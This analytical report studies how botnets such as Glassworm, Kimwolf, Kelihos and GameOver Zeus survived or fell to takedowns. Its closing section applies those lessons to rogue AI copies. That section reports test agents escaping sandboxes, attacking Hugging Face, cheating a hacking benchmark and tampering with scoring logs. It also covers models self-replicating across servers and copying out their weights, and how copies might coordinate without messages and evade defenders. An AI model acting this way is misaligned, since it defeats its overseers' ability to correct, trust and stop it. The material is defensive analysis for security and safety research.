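Nobody has published a reliable count of the victims. The Eclipse Foundation, which runs Open VSX, said the attackers had used automated downloads to make their extensions look popular, which inflated the download counts, according to Security Point Break's *GlassWorm is Back as GlassWASM, Hiding in Open VSX Extensions* (2026). CrowdStrike's account of the takedown gives no number of infected computers.

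### Four places to find the server

Solana is a blockchain, a public ledger of transactions that many independent computers copy and whose past entries nobody can change. Transactions can carry short notes, and Glassworm's operators used these to post the address of their current server. The bots watched one account, or wallet, for the latest note. No company could remove the notes. But a bot doesn't keep its own copy of the ledger, so it has to read the notes through a gateway, a public server that handles queries about the blockchain. The note is also useful only if the server it names is running.

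BitTorrent's distributed hash table is an index that normally helps people find others sharing the same file. Glassworm's remote-control program searched it for settings stored under public keys built into the malware. No company runs this index either. It accepts new versions of these settings only if they are signed with the matching secret key, so defenders could not publish false ones under the same key, the way Holz and colleagues had against Storm. But the settings expire unless somebody keeps republishing them, and they are stored on strangers' computers, which may go offline.

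The third channel was Google Calendar, where event titles contained part of a server address, encoded. Few companies would block Google, and a developer's computer contacts it all day, so the look-up was unlikely to be blocked or noticed. The channel depended entirely on Google, which could delete the calendar or close the account behind it.

The fourth channel was a set of ordinary servers, rented from hosting companies that could switch them off. These servers sent the bots further malware, and the other three channels existed to direct bots to them. Glassworm was therefore still a centralized botnet, although its operators had protected the other three channels better than the servers.

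Other criminals have used public services in the same way. *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers* (Markovic, 2026) describes malware that found its command servers by reading a poem on GitHub. The poem disguised the addresses well, but GitHub could remove it.

### What a permanent record is worth

Suppose defenders seize Glassworm's server at noon. The note on the blockchain still gives that server's address, so every bot that reads it reaches the defenders or gets no answer. At three o'clock the operator rents another server and posts a new note, and the bots find it the next time they check. The operator has lost three hours and had to pay for another server, but has lost no bots. If the bots had only one built-in address, the operator might have lost them all.

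In *GlassWASM*, an analysis for the security company Socket, Edwards (2026) cites reports of about 50 such notes during the campaign. The operators apparently changed servers often and easily.

The ledger also helps defenders, because anyone who knows the operator's wallet can see every address posted there and when. A Glassworm operator could not withdraw an old note, whereas Storm's operators changed their keys every day. The bots only read the ledger, so the operators still needed a server to collect stolen data and to control individual computers.

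### Four channels at the same moment

CrowdStrike carried out the takedown with Google and the Shadowserver Foundation at 14:00 UTC on 26 May. It says taking down only one channel would have let the operators recover quickly through the others. If defenders had shut down only the rented servers, the operators could have announced new ones on the blockchain. If Google had deleted only the calendar events, the bots could have used Solana or BitTorrent instead. And if defenders had somehow blocked all three look-ups but left the servers running, any bot still in contact could have received a new version of the malware with new places to look. Operation Tovar had closed GameOver Zeus's four routes together for the same reason.

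CyberScoop's *CrowdStrike disrupts Glassworm botnet that preyed on open-source supply chain* wrongly describes the targets as four servers under the attackers' control, when three of the four channels ran on other people's systems. The article also reports comments from Piotr Kijewski, who heads Shadowserver, and John Hultquist of Google's Threat Intelligence Group. Kijewski said his organisation had helped with some analysis and data sharing but that CrowdStrike had done most of the work. Hultquist wrote that Google was working with partners against attackers who abuse its products, but did not say what Google had done in this case.

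Afterwards, according to CrowdStrike, all infected machines contacted an address that the company runs (a sinkhole). CrowdStrike published the address so that companies could find their infected computers by searching their network records for it. The malware stayed on those computers, and the operators still had the passwords and keys it had stolen.

No arrests were announced after the operation. CrowdStrike thinks the operators are probably in Russia, because the malware shut itself down on computers set up for Russia and neighbouring countries and its code contained comments in Russian. The company concedes that neither sign is proof, since others could copy the shutdown check and the comments may come from AI tools rather than a native speaker. It presented the lack of a long court process as an advantage. Its head of counter-adversary operations, Adam Meyers, told CyberScoop that the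 aim was to make the operators spend their time rebuilding, and that such an operation may not eliminate them.

### What is not public about the Solana channel

CrowdStrike writes that the blockchain record "cannot be taken offline through conventional means", but lists the blockchain among the four channels it disrupted and does not explain how. The notes must still be on the ledger, so the defenders must have interfered somewhere else.

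They may have taken over the server that the latest note named. The operators' own note would then have sent the bots to CrowdStrike, which fits the sinkhole, but only until the operators posted another note. CrowdStrike may instead have found a way to make the bots accept an address of its choosing, which could work for as long as the old malware stayed in use. Or the companies that run the gateways may have refused to answer queries about the wallet, in which case the effect would depend on how many gateways cooperated. No public evidence favours any of these explanations over the others.

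The difference matters for CrowdStrike's statement that infected machines "can no longer receive new instructions or payloads". If the defenders had only taken over a server, the statement was true that day, but the operators could have regained control with one transaction. CrowdStrike may have good reasons for its silence, since ZeroAccess's operators fixed a weakness soon after researchers published it, and whoever wrote Glassworm could do the same.

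### New extensions in June

On 9 and 10 June a single account published two more malicious extensions on Open VSX. Both were copies of real but long-neglected extensions, with the same names, version numbers and descriptions. Edwards named the malware GlassWASM and attributed it to Glassworm's developer with medium confidence. GlassWASM watched a Solana wallet for notes in the same unusual format Glassworm had used. Open VSX removed the extensions quickly after Socket reported them.

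The operator posted the wallet's earliest note on 23 May, three days before the takedown, and another on 4 June. So the operator had set up the wallet before CrowdStrike's takedown and could still use it afterwards. It may have been a reserve that the defenders did not know about, or part of a separate operation. In either case the attackers were looking for new victims, but Edwards does not report that they had recovered any of the old bots.

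The notes named a server with an ordinary domain name. When Edwards tested the server, two days after the extensions appeared, it delivered no malware. Edwards suggested that the attackers had noticed the investigation or that the server answered only selected victims. A registry can redirect the domain name to a sinkhole, and all bots that read the note will then reach the sinkhole until the operator posts a different name. Security Point Break therefore went too far in concluding that a blockchain pointer leaves defenders nothing to sinkhole.

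The activity continued into the autumn. Boychenko (2026) reported in *Pretty Themes, Hidden Loaders* on two malicious editor themes linked to Glassworm, with thousands of installations across Open VSX and Microsoft's marketplace.

### Kimwolf's move to Ethereum

Kimwolf, a botnet of mostly Android television boxes, used ordinary domain names at first and switched to a blockchain only after losing several of them. Its operators used it to flood websites with traffic and to route other people's connections through the boxes. *Kimwolf Exposed*, by the Chinese research group XLab, describes how the group gained control of one of the botnet's domains around 1 December 2025. On 4 December unknown parties disabled another domain, and many bots that could no longer reach their usual server connected to XLab's instead. XLab recorded 1.83 million IP addresses that day.

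XLab could count these bots but not command them, because a bot accepted orders only after the server had proved its identity with a cryptographic signature. On 10 December someone disabled another domain. Two days later the operators began to publish their server's address in the Ethereum Name Service, a name directory on the Ethereum blockchain. The takedowns had worked, but the operators took just over a week to replace the part that had failed.

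In February, Unit 42 (2026), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a version that could read the Ethereum record through any of five public gateways, which it tried in random order. If that failed, it turned to a server on Tor, a network that hides where servers are. Yet the team traced 22 machines with the same identifying key to a single hosting provider in Saint Petersburg. Srizbi's operators had similarly kept every server in one San Jose data centre in 2008.

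On 19 March 2026 American authorities seized domains, virtual servers and other equipment used by Kimwolf and three other botnets, which together had infected over three million devices. The same day, police in Canada and Germany acted against the people suspected of running them. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) does not mention the Ethereum record, so it is unclear whether anyone tried to interfere with it. In May Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old man in Ottawa on suspicion of building and operating Kimwolf, as KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported. He was later extradited to the United States.

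In August, CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say* suggested that the botnet was running again on code that police could not easily disrupt. The evidence for this is thin, because the new version predates the March seizure and Unit 42's dated observations of its servers end in early February. The observations show that the operators had prepared for a seizure, but not that the botnet survived the one in March. CyberScoop also notes that it is unclear whether the original group made the new version.

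Private companies acted against all of Glassworm's channels at once, but its operators remained free, and probably related malware appeared within two weeks. Police seized Kimwolf's infrastructure and arrested a suspect, and nobody has clearly documented a return. The arrest may explain the difference, as it did with Kelihos, but Kimwolf's operators also had more to rebuild than Glassworm's, who could start again with a copied extension and a new note.

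### What defenders can still watch

Chainalysis' *EtherHiding & Blockchain Dead Drops* (2026) reports that attacks using blockchains in this way increased 5.2-fold in a year and that government-backed groups, including North Korean and Iranian ones, now account for most of them. Chainalysis, which sells blockchain-tracing tools, had identified only a little over 15 campaigns, so the growth started from a small base. The company considers the technique dangerous because it makes campaigns last longer, but does not think it makes them more destructive.

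Since defenders can't delete the records, *The challenge of defending against bulletproof dead drops on public blockchains* (Raghuprasad, 2026) advises them to look for the bots' queries instead. A bot has to contact a gateway before it can find its server, and somebody may be monitoring the network it uses to do so. Unit 42 gives similar advice for Kimwolf, because a television box has no ordinary reason to query Ethereum. But most of these boxes are in homes, where nobody checks the traffic. Glassworm's victims often worked at companies that do check it, but a programmer who writes cryptocurrency software may query Solana every day, so the bots' queries may not stand out. One of the two extensions copied in June was a tool for such programmers.

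## What the cases have in common and where they differ

For each of the nine botnets in the table, the time runs from when it took the form described to the event that broke it. Defenders left Sality largely alone for most of its 18 years as a peer-to-peer network, so the times reflect neglect as well as the difficulty of a takedown.

| Botnet | How orders travelled | Who could issue them | Fallback | What broke it | Time defenders needed | Did it return? |
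|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Srizbi | Central servers in one building | Several operators, each with their own bots | Generated domain names | Loss of the servers, then Microsoft's removal tool | About 20 months | Partly, after two weeks, but not after the cleaning |
| Emotet | Central servers in tiers | The operators, or whoever held the servers | A list of other servers | Police seizure and an uninstaller | Six to seven years | After almost ten months, with new bots |
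| Storm | Central servers found through a file-sharing index | The operators, but outsiders could forge orders | None | Microsoft's removal tool, after which the operators gave up | About 20 months | No, but Waledac was probably a rewrite |
| Conficker | Generated domain names, later also peer to peer | The holder of one signing key | In version C, 50,000 names a day | Blocking of the names (the peer-to-peer channel stayed open) | Three months | No, the operators abandoned it |
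| Kelihos | Peer to peer, with central servers above | The holder of one signing key | Domain names leading to infected computers | Poisoned peer lists and, in 2017, an arrest | Over six years | New versions until the arrest |
| ZeroAccess | Peer to peer, with central servers for click fraud | The holder of one signing key | None | A partial sinkhole, then loss of the central servers | About two and a half years | Twice, with the remaining bots |
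| GameOver Zeus | Peer to peer for updates, servers for daily orders | One key holder for updates, over 20 groups for their own bots | 1,000 names a week | Closure of four routes at once | Under three years | Only a short-lived variant |
| Sality | Peer to peer | The holder of one signing key | None built in | Poisoned peer lists and seized domains | 18 years | Too early to tell |
| Glassworm | Central servers found through public services | The operators | Three look-up services | Action against four channels at once | Over a year | Similar malware after two weeks |

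The last column covers two kinds of recovery. The operators of Srizbi and ZeroAccess regained old bots because defenders had left open a route to those bots. The operators of Emotet and Kelihos had to infect new computers. In none of the nine cases are operators known to have regained most of their old bots after defenders had closed every route in use.

Some reports of a return rest on weaker evidence than either. ITPro's *History tells us ALPHV will likely recover from recent takedown* says that Qakbot, a botnet that police disrupted in 2023, had recovered within three months, but its evidence is a new phishing campaign that was still small. "Takedown" is also a loose term. Shirazi (2015) uses it for actions that disrupt a botnet's command infrastructure. By that definition, the early Kelihos takedowns all succeeded, although the same man had a new botnet after each one.

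### How much slower is a peer-to-peer order?

Suppose an operator has 200,000 bots, each of which checks in with a central server every 30 minutes. Every bot receives a new order within half an hour. The server has to answer about 111 bots a second, which is not a heavy load.

Suppose the operator gives the order to one bot in a peer-to-peer network, and in each round every bot that has the order passes it to ten new peers. The number of bots with the order grows elevenfold per round, to 11, 121, 1,331, 14,641 and 161,051. The sixth round reaches the rest, so the order takes about three hours to reach every bot.

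In the example, no two bots ever pick the same peer. If they picked peers at random, about 54% of the bots would have the order after five rounds, compared with 81% in the example. After six rounds, only about 400 bots would still be without it, so overlapping picks add roughly one round.

Other omissions matter more. In either design, many bots are switched off at any given time. In a peer-to-peer network, most bots may also be non-routable, which leaves the few routable ones to do most of the relaying. But an operator can spread an order faster by giving it to a thousand bots at the start.

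The interval between contacts makes the largest difference, and Rossow and colleagues list it for each botnet they studied. At ten new peers a round, six rounds would take three minutes at Waledac's interval of 30 seconds, about 26 minutes in the second version of ZeroAccess, an hour in Kelihos and four hours in Sality. Tillmann Werner thought the Kelihos operators had only 10 to 15 minutes to save their botnet in March 2012. On these figures, an update sent to one Kelihos bot would have reached most of the others too late.

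GameOver's thieves could not have waited that long. Operators in general tended to use peer-to-peer channels for tasks that could wait and central servers for the rest. Rossow and colleagues compared eight peer-to-peer families and classed five as hybrids with some central servers. ZeroAccess was one of the three they classed as purely peer to peer, but its click-fraud programs took instructions from central servers.

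### Random losses and chosen targets

A botnet loses computers all the time as owners clean them or throw them out. These losses are close to random, but a defender can choose which machines to remove. Albert, Jeong and Barabási showed in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000) that a network that tolerates one kind of loss may not tolerate the other.

They generated two networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. One spread the links fairly evenly. The other was "scale-free", meaning that most nodes had very few links and a few hubs had many. Removing 5% of the nodes at random left the average path between nodes in the scale-free network unchanged, but removing the 5% with the most links doubled it. When they kept removing the best-connected nodes, the scale-free network fell apart after losing 18% of its nodes and the even one after losing 28%. On a map of the internet's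 6,209 constituent networks, the same happened after about 3% were removed.

Dagon, Gu and colleagues applied this kind of analysis to botnets in 2007, in a taxonomy that compares structures by how useful they are to the operator. They used several measures:

- The size of the largest group of bots that are still linked together, since an order can reach only those.
- The bandwidth the bots have to spare, which matters for flooding a website.
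- The length of the paths between bots, which determines how fast an order spreads.
- Transitivity, or how often two contacts of the same bot are also in contact with each other. High transitivity gives an order other ways round when a bot drops out.

In their models, targeted removal worked particularly well against scale-free botnets. The researchers saw no structural way for operators to make such a network more robust without giving up some transitivity. Botnets with randomly spread links, which the researchers associated with peer-to-peer designs, resisted both random and targeted removal.

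A centralized botnet is the extreme case of a network with a hub. Any two bots are two steps apart, through the server, so orders travel fast. But removing the server cuts off every bot.

Real peer-to-peer botnets also had hubs, so the 2007 models look too favorable to the operator. The 2012 counts suggest that only about 1% of bots in the larger Sality network and 4% in GameOver Zeus could be reached by other bots, though the true shares may be somewhat higher because crawlers miss some reachable bots. The rest depended on these few for every order and new contact, which is why CrowdStrike targeted the best-connected bots in Sality in 2026.

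The numerical breaking points that Albert and colleagues found don't apply to botnets, because the networks they studied could not repair themselves. Bots replace lost contacts, and in the 2012 tests isolated routable bots soon rejoined the network. Defenders had to remove links faster than the bots restored them, which explains why most successful attacks filled the peer lists with sinkholes instead of just emptying them.

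### Many machines, one authority

Seven of the nine botnets used other people's computers or public services to carry orders or to help bots find those orders. In all seven, one person or group intended to keep control of the software the bots ran. Storm's operators failed to secure that control, but they never meant to share it. GameOver's network served many separate groups, but only one man could update the malware for all of them. Srizbi's operators divided command most thoroughly, and their botnet had the plainest central design of the nine.

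Operators had good reason to separate the network that carried commands from the authority to issue them, since a bot that accepts commands from anyone is worth little to the person who paid to infect it. Signing commands also took little effort, because one key works for any number of bots.

Signing orders may also have helped botnets survive, but the evidence is weak. Three of the eight families that Rossow and colleagues compared accepted unsigned orders: Storm, Waledac and Miner, a botnet that generated bitcoins for its operators and lasted only eight months. All three were gone by November 2012, while the four families still active all signed their orders. But Nugache also signed its orders, and it disappeared. Defenders took down Waledac by seizing its domains and corrupting its peer lists, and Storm's operators had gone silent before anyone publicly demonstrated forged orders. Later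 botnets were better designed in several ways at once, so signing can't fully explain why they lasted.

Keeping a single authority also meant that losing one person could end the botnet. There is no public record of defenders capturing the signing key in any of these cases, but arresting Kelihos's operator had much the same effect.

### Strangers in the network

A defender who poses as a bot in a centralized botnet has little influence on the other bots, but one who joins a peer-to-peer botnet can change which machines are on the other bots' peer lists. The operator can't close the network to newcomers, because the network loses bots every day and must replace them.

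The botnets differed in how much of a bot's peer list a newcomer could replace in one exchange. According to Rossow and colleagues, a newcomer could replace the entire list in Kelihos, 20 entries in Storm, 16 in the second version of ZeroAccess, 10 in GameOver Zeus and one in Sality. They judged the two with the lowest numbers, GameOver Zeus and Sality, the hardest to sinkhole.

These precautions had drawbacks. A Sality bot that had lost its contacts could get only one new address per request. Defenders could exploit GameOver's automatic blocking of frequent callers to make bots block their real peers. Both botnets also still had to admit machines that followed the rules, so defenders could get in by following them for as long as necessary.

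Kapko credits Sality's peer-to-peer design with keeping it safe from system-wide disruption for so long. The design certainly made Sality harder to attack. But GameOver lasted less than three years with a design about as strong, because its thefts gave banks, police and researchers a reason to put in the effort an attack required.

### Why defenders had to act all at once

A fallback makes a takedown harder, because the operator can keep control through any route the defenders leave open. If defenders have a 90% chance of closing each of four routes, and the chances are independent, they have only a 66% chance of closing all four.

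In practice the chances are not independent, because an operator who notices that one channel is down can use another to update the bots. This is why defenders attacked all of GameOver Zeus's channels at the same time, and later did the same to Glassworm.

Fallbacks thus shifted part of the coordination problem from the botnets' operators to the defenders. The Conficker Working Group and the partners in Operation Tovar both had to bring together organisations from many countries, while the operators only had to change their software.

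Each extra route also gave defenders a new way into the botnet. They used the domain names that bots generated to count Srizbi's bots and to give GameOver's bots a false peer list. Sality had no designed fallback, but the web addresses that supplied its programs were one in effect. *23-Year-Old Sality P2P Botnet Disrupted* (Arghire, 2026) counts the takedown of those addresses as part of the operation.

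### A measure of what takedowns missed

People usually judge a takedown by indirect signs, such as spam volume. In 2013, Nadji and colleagues tried to measure how much of a botnet's domain-name infrastructure defenders had overlooked. They used a large North American internet provider's records of the names its customers had looked up and the addresses those names had led to.

For each takedown, they started with the domain names the defenders had targeted. They listed the addresses those names had pointed to in the previous week, then every other name that had pointed to the same addresses. Some of these names could be harmless, so they picked out the ones that known malware had contacted and those with a poor reputation. They also ran samples of the malware while making its servers appear to be gone, to see what it would contact next. If a sample kept trying new destinations as it ran,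 it was probably generating domain names or contacting peers.

They then calculated a "takedown improvement ratio", the median number of daily lookups for a set of related names divided by the median for the names the defenders took, over 14 days around the takedown. If the related names had a median of 5,000 lookups a day and the names taken had 1,000, the ratio would be 5. A ratio of 1 or less suggests the defenders had found the names that mattered.

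| Takedown | Names that known malware contacted | Names with a poor reputation | All related names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelihos, September 2011 | 0.9 | 5.7 | 10.2 |
| Zeus, March 2012 | 1.0 | 3.9 | 14.3 |
| 3322.org, September 2012 | 13.8 | 19.0 | 654.9 |

The researchers judged the Kelihos takedown largely successful, because lookups of the targeted names stopped completely. The Zeus result was mixed. Microsoft had redirected many names that the court order did not list and had apparently taken some from another group's sinkhole. The operation against 3322.org, a domain that the Nitol botnet used, missed the most. Microsoft took over the name service for the whole domain, but other names that malware used to reach the same addresses kept working.

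The ratio has limits. The last column is an upper bound because it includes legitimate names, and a poor reputation doesn't prove that a name belonged to the botnet in question. The number of lookups is also only a rough measure of the number of bots. Most importantly, the method measures domain names, but Kelihos ran mainly on its peer-to-peer network. Nadji and colleagues called that network a backup that may have helped the botnet come back, but Kaspersky had sinkholed it, and the operator returned with newly infected computers. None of the 2,825 Zeus samples they tested could fall back on a peer-to-peer network or generated domain names, which fits the finding that the seizure had no effect on GameOver.

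They wrote that 42 of the 45 active botnets in their forecast had no contingency plan for losing their servers, but their results list 17 of those 42 as having a fixed set of backup domain names. Domain seizures would still be enough, as they concluded, provided that somebody found the backup names first so that defenders could seize them along with the main ones.

### How long the effects last

The best recent evaluation of takedowns is *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025), which studied "booters", websites that rent out denial-of-service attacks for a few dollars a month. Some booters use botnets, but many use misconfigured servers instead. On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized the domains of 48 of the largest booters, about half of those then in operation. A second wave of seizures in May 2023 hit 11 booters, nine of them for the second time.

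Of the 48 in the first wave, 25 came back, with a median delay of 19 hours. All 11 in the second wave came back, with a median delay of 42 hours. Their customers were slower to move to the new domains, which received 80% to 90% fewer visits than the old ones had.

The researchers measured attacks using two networks of decoy servers, alerts from a security company and the booters' own statistics. They modelled the trend and seasonal variation to estimate how many attacks there would have been without the seizures. The first wave coincided with a fall of 20% to 40%, which lasted at most about six weeks. Attacks often dip around Christmas anyway, so the researchers treat that figure as an upper bound. The second wave had no clear effect. *Taking Down Booters*, a summary on the Cambridge researchers' blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, adds that attacks in some cases rose above their earlier level.

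Much of the recovery came from new, smaller booters, not just from seized ones winning back their customers. The two largest had survived both waves. Spam had returned in a similar way after the McColo shutdown.

Booters are easier to restart than botnets, since an operator needs only a new domain and some advertising, so six weeks is probably too short an estimate for a botnet that has lost its bots. No comparable study has covered the botnet operations of 2025 and 2026. Arnold (2026), writing for Spamhaus, reported that criminals had fewer safe places to host command servers after the police actions of late 2025, but were adapting. After the 2026 action against Aisuru, a botnet of household devices, the security strategist Crystal Morin told SC Media that "we must not confuse disruption with victory", because such actions delay attackers but leave the vulnerable devices in place.

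### Other explanations for the outcomes

A botnet's design is only one reason it survived or fell, and nine cases are too few to separate the effect of design from that of other factors. Profit, for example, gave Kelihos's operator a reason to rebuild and the money to buy new bots, but GameOver's large thefts led to the most thorough attack on a botnet at the time.

Arrests explain less about why botnets stay down than the Kelihos case suggests. Emotet, ZeroAccess and Kelihos returned while their main operators were free, and Kelihos did not return after its operator's arrest. But GameOver, Storm and Conficker stayed down even though nobody had arrested the people who ran them. Vu and colleagues add that in a market with many suppliers, removing one person may mainly help competitors.

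Some operators, including Conficker's and, for a few months, ZeroAccess's, apparently stopped while they could still reach their bots. An outside observer can't tell whether fear, fatigue or better opportunities elsewhere made them stop, so a defender may take credit for a decision that had other causes.

The choice of cases also introduces bias. Companies and police announce operations that go well, usually within days, before anyone can know whether the effect will last. Nadji and colleagues chose their three takedowns because they were recent and prominent, and Dittrich's nine were also well publicised. Failed attempts are less likely to appear in such lists. But famous botnets were often unusually hard to remove. If nearly all ordinary botnets in 2013 depended on domain names that defenders could seize, the typical operator was far less protected than those in the table.

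The defenders also improved over the same years. Werner, for example, worked on Storm, Kelihos, GameOver Zeus and Sality between 2008 and 2026. When an attack that had failed before worked against a later botnet, part of the reason may be what a small group of people had learned in between.

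## What the cases suggest about many copies of a rogue AI

In all nine botnets, people outside the network gave the orders, and the bots had no aims of their own. If an AI escaped from its developers and ran as many scattered copies, perhaps nobody outside the group of copies would give orders, and each copy could make its own decisions. The copies might act under one command, as bots do, or they might ignore or fight one another.

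A rogue AI is an AI system that acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and that they cannot easily stop. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) defines a copy as "a running, separated copy" of the system, with the same functionality, on another device. Under this definition, a model file on a disk is not a copy until it is running.

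To run, a copy of a language model needs its weights, the billions of numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. It also needs a harness, the software through which it runs programs and reads the results, and a prompt containing its instructions. As it works, each copy builds up its own context, a record of what it has read and done.

Copies of a rogue AI can share a goal without having a single commander. Suppose ten copies aim to collect money for the same account. If copy 1 assigns the work and the others obey, defenders can try to remove copy 1 or impersonate it. If each copy decides for itself, defenders have no commander to remove, but two copies may do the same job or undo each other's work.

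### From a threat model to working copies

In 2024 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, described a threat it called rogue replication. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), METR treated AI agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate class of threat. At the time, AI models could not complete every step of rogue replication.

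In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 groups that test parts of self-replication, such as obtaining computing resources and getting a model running on them. They tested five leading models and found no credible threat of self-replication, although the models succeeded at many of these parts. In another 2025 test, by Pan and colleagues, a model copied itself in 70% of attempts, but the researchers gave it access to the target computer from the start.

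In a single test, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research prompted an agent to both break into a server and install a working copy of a model there. The table shows the results for three open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of weights. The success rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Chips needed | Rental cost per hour | Runs that produced a working copy |
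|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Two Nvidia H100s | $5–8 | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | One Nvidia A100 | $1–2 | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | One Nvidia A100 | $1–2 | 16 of 48 (33%) |

Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 runs. Anthropic does not release its weights for download and the model had no access to them, so it installed the largest Qwen model instead. Opus 4, released nine months earlier, succeeded in 2 of 36 runs.

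The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada, and it copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each copy received the original prompt and started the next attack without human help. The researchers then stopped the experiment.

That chain was a demonstration and does not show how often such chains succeed. In a separate series with the largest Qwen model, the success rate was 19% at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. If each copy had only one attempt, about one chain in a thousand would complete all three steps. But a copy that fails may be able to try again, so a low success rate may only slow the spread.

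The targets were also easy. Each server had one deliberate flaw, no other defences and a login the agent could find, and the prompt named the server. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding poorly protected servers with suitable chips. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reported that experts thought it was too soon to panic, though one of them, Casanova-Mazet, stressed how fast the success rates had risen.

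Researchers at the University of Toronto and other institutions have also made a prototype virus whose copies spread in a similar way, according to *Import AI 467* (Clark, 2026). The virus runs its AI model on the computers it infects, so its makers do not have to supply the computing power.

These tests measure whether an AI can copy itself, not whether it would try. Air and colleagues distinguish an AI that a person deliberately releases from one that copies itself on its own initiative. In the first case, the person could keep command of the AI much as a botnet operator does. For an AI acting alone, the evidence on motive is mixed. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that no model spontaneously tried to replicate itself in its tests, even as measured ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. But Air and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and others on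 Claude 3 Opus. After training on documents saying it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests, the model copied out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials.

### What 1,200 agents did in July 2026

In July 2026, several AI models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* identifies the main model as a research prototype that OpenAI had not intended to release. To check its findings, OpenAI brought in outside advisers, including CrowdStrike, which disrupted Sality and Glassworm.

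Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, and that about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. The agents were trying to get past a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, investigated how the agents behaved.

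The agents worked in separate sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep test programs away from other systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they found a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task within four hours. They then worked together for days to get the scoring system to accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with its logs.

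This incident is the best evidence so far that many instances of AI models can coordinate without being asked to. But the agents were not the scattered population that METR had described. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, uses the incident as his main example and writes that AI systems have now broken into and out of computer systems, but that full escape remains hypothetical. The agents shared a message board, and scattered copies that relied on a single meeting place would have the same weakness as a centralized botnet.

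Researchers disagree about how well rogue copies would coordinate. Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that misalignment arising during a task may be correlated across instances of a model, and that rogue swarms may tend to have ambitious goals. He cites the Hugging Face attack and a case in which Anthropic's agents coordinated while pressing the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malware.

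Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives more reason for doubt. In its experiments, current agents had trouble working together as peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. The researchers concluded that coordination does not follow automatically from intelligence or from the alignment of each agent, but predicted that agents which specialise and coordinate will eventually do better than agents searching separately.

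Nobody has run an experiment comparing scattered AI copies with a botnet, so any conclusion about AI copies drawn from botnets is an inference, even where measured results support part of it.

### A copy can work without orders

After Storm's operators fell silent, tens of thousands of computers were still infected but received no new tasks. A bot without an operator can still do harm, but only by repeating what its program already does. Sality's clipboard-hijacking malware can keep redirecting payments, for example, and Conficker kept infecting computers.

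An AI copy could choose new tasks without any connection to the other copies. Air and colleagues found that a copy had no external dependencies once its weights had been transferred. In the chain across four machines, the first machine sent no orders to the last, so defenders would have had no command channel to cut. Isolating the bots was enough to take a peer-to-peer botnet away from its operator, but isolated AI copies would keep working, and defenders would still have to find each one and switch it off.

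This resembles malware released with the target and date of an attack already written into it. An AI copy would need a less complete plan, because it could adapt to what it found. But a defender who captured a copy could still read its prompt and probably much of its context.

Losing contact would still hinder the copies, because they could not tell one another which jobs they had finished or which methods had failed. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed jobs for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. Without any interference from a defender, they flooded the system with automated requests, and in one run it accepted only 117 of 2.4 million.

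The limits of isolation also matter for the most drastic countermeasures that researchers have studied. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, examines three ways to respond to a dangerous AI that has spread around the world: high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which damages electronics; a global shutdown of the internet; and specialised AI tools. Vermeer chose options that one actor could in principle use alone and at short notice.

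A global shutdown would extend the McColo disconnection to the whole internet. It would separate the copies and stop them from reaching new computers, but a copy with its own weights and power supply could keep running. Losing the connection is usually most of what it takes to defeat a botnet, but it might only delay AI copies. Everyone else would lose the internet too, including the defenders trying to find the copies.

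### Choosing alike without messages

Copies with the same weights may make the same choice without exchanging a message. When Anthropic started 30 agents on the same game project at the same time, 18 of them chose the same name for their branch of the code. In another experiment, agents selling the same product matched one another's prices to the penny. They had no direct way to communicate, but they could all see a public price list.

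Eighteen out of 30 is a lot of agreement for a free choice, but it is far less than among Conficker's bots, which all computed the same domain names from the date. If each AI copy has a 60% chance of making the most common choice, and the copies choose independently, five copies will all make it only about 8% of the time. They might agree more often on a choice with fewer reasonable options.

Making similar choices can also hurt the copies. Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. The agents could communicate, yet they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time, which reduced their rewards. Similar choices also waste effort on jobs that require the copies to do different things, such as searching different places.

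Defenders who had the weights could run the model to see what it tended to choose, much as defenders computed Conficker's domain names in advance. Their predictions would be less certain, because an AI's choice depends on its context as well as its weights. But each copy would face the same uncertainty about the others, so copies that agreed more reliably without messages would also be easier for defenders to predict.

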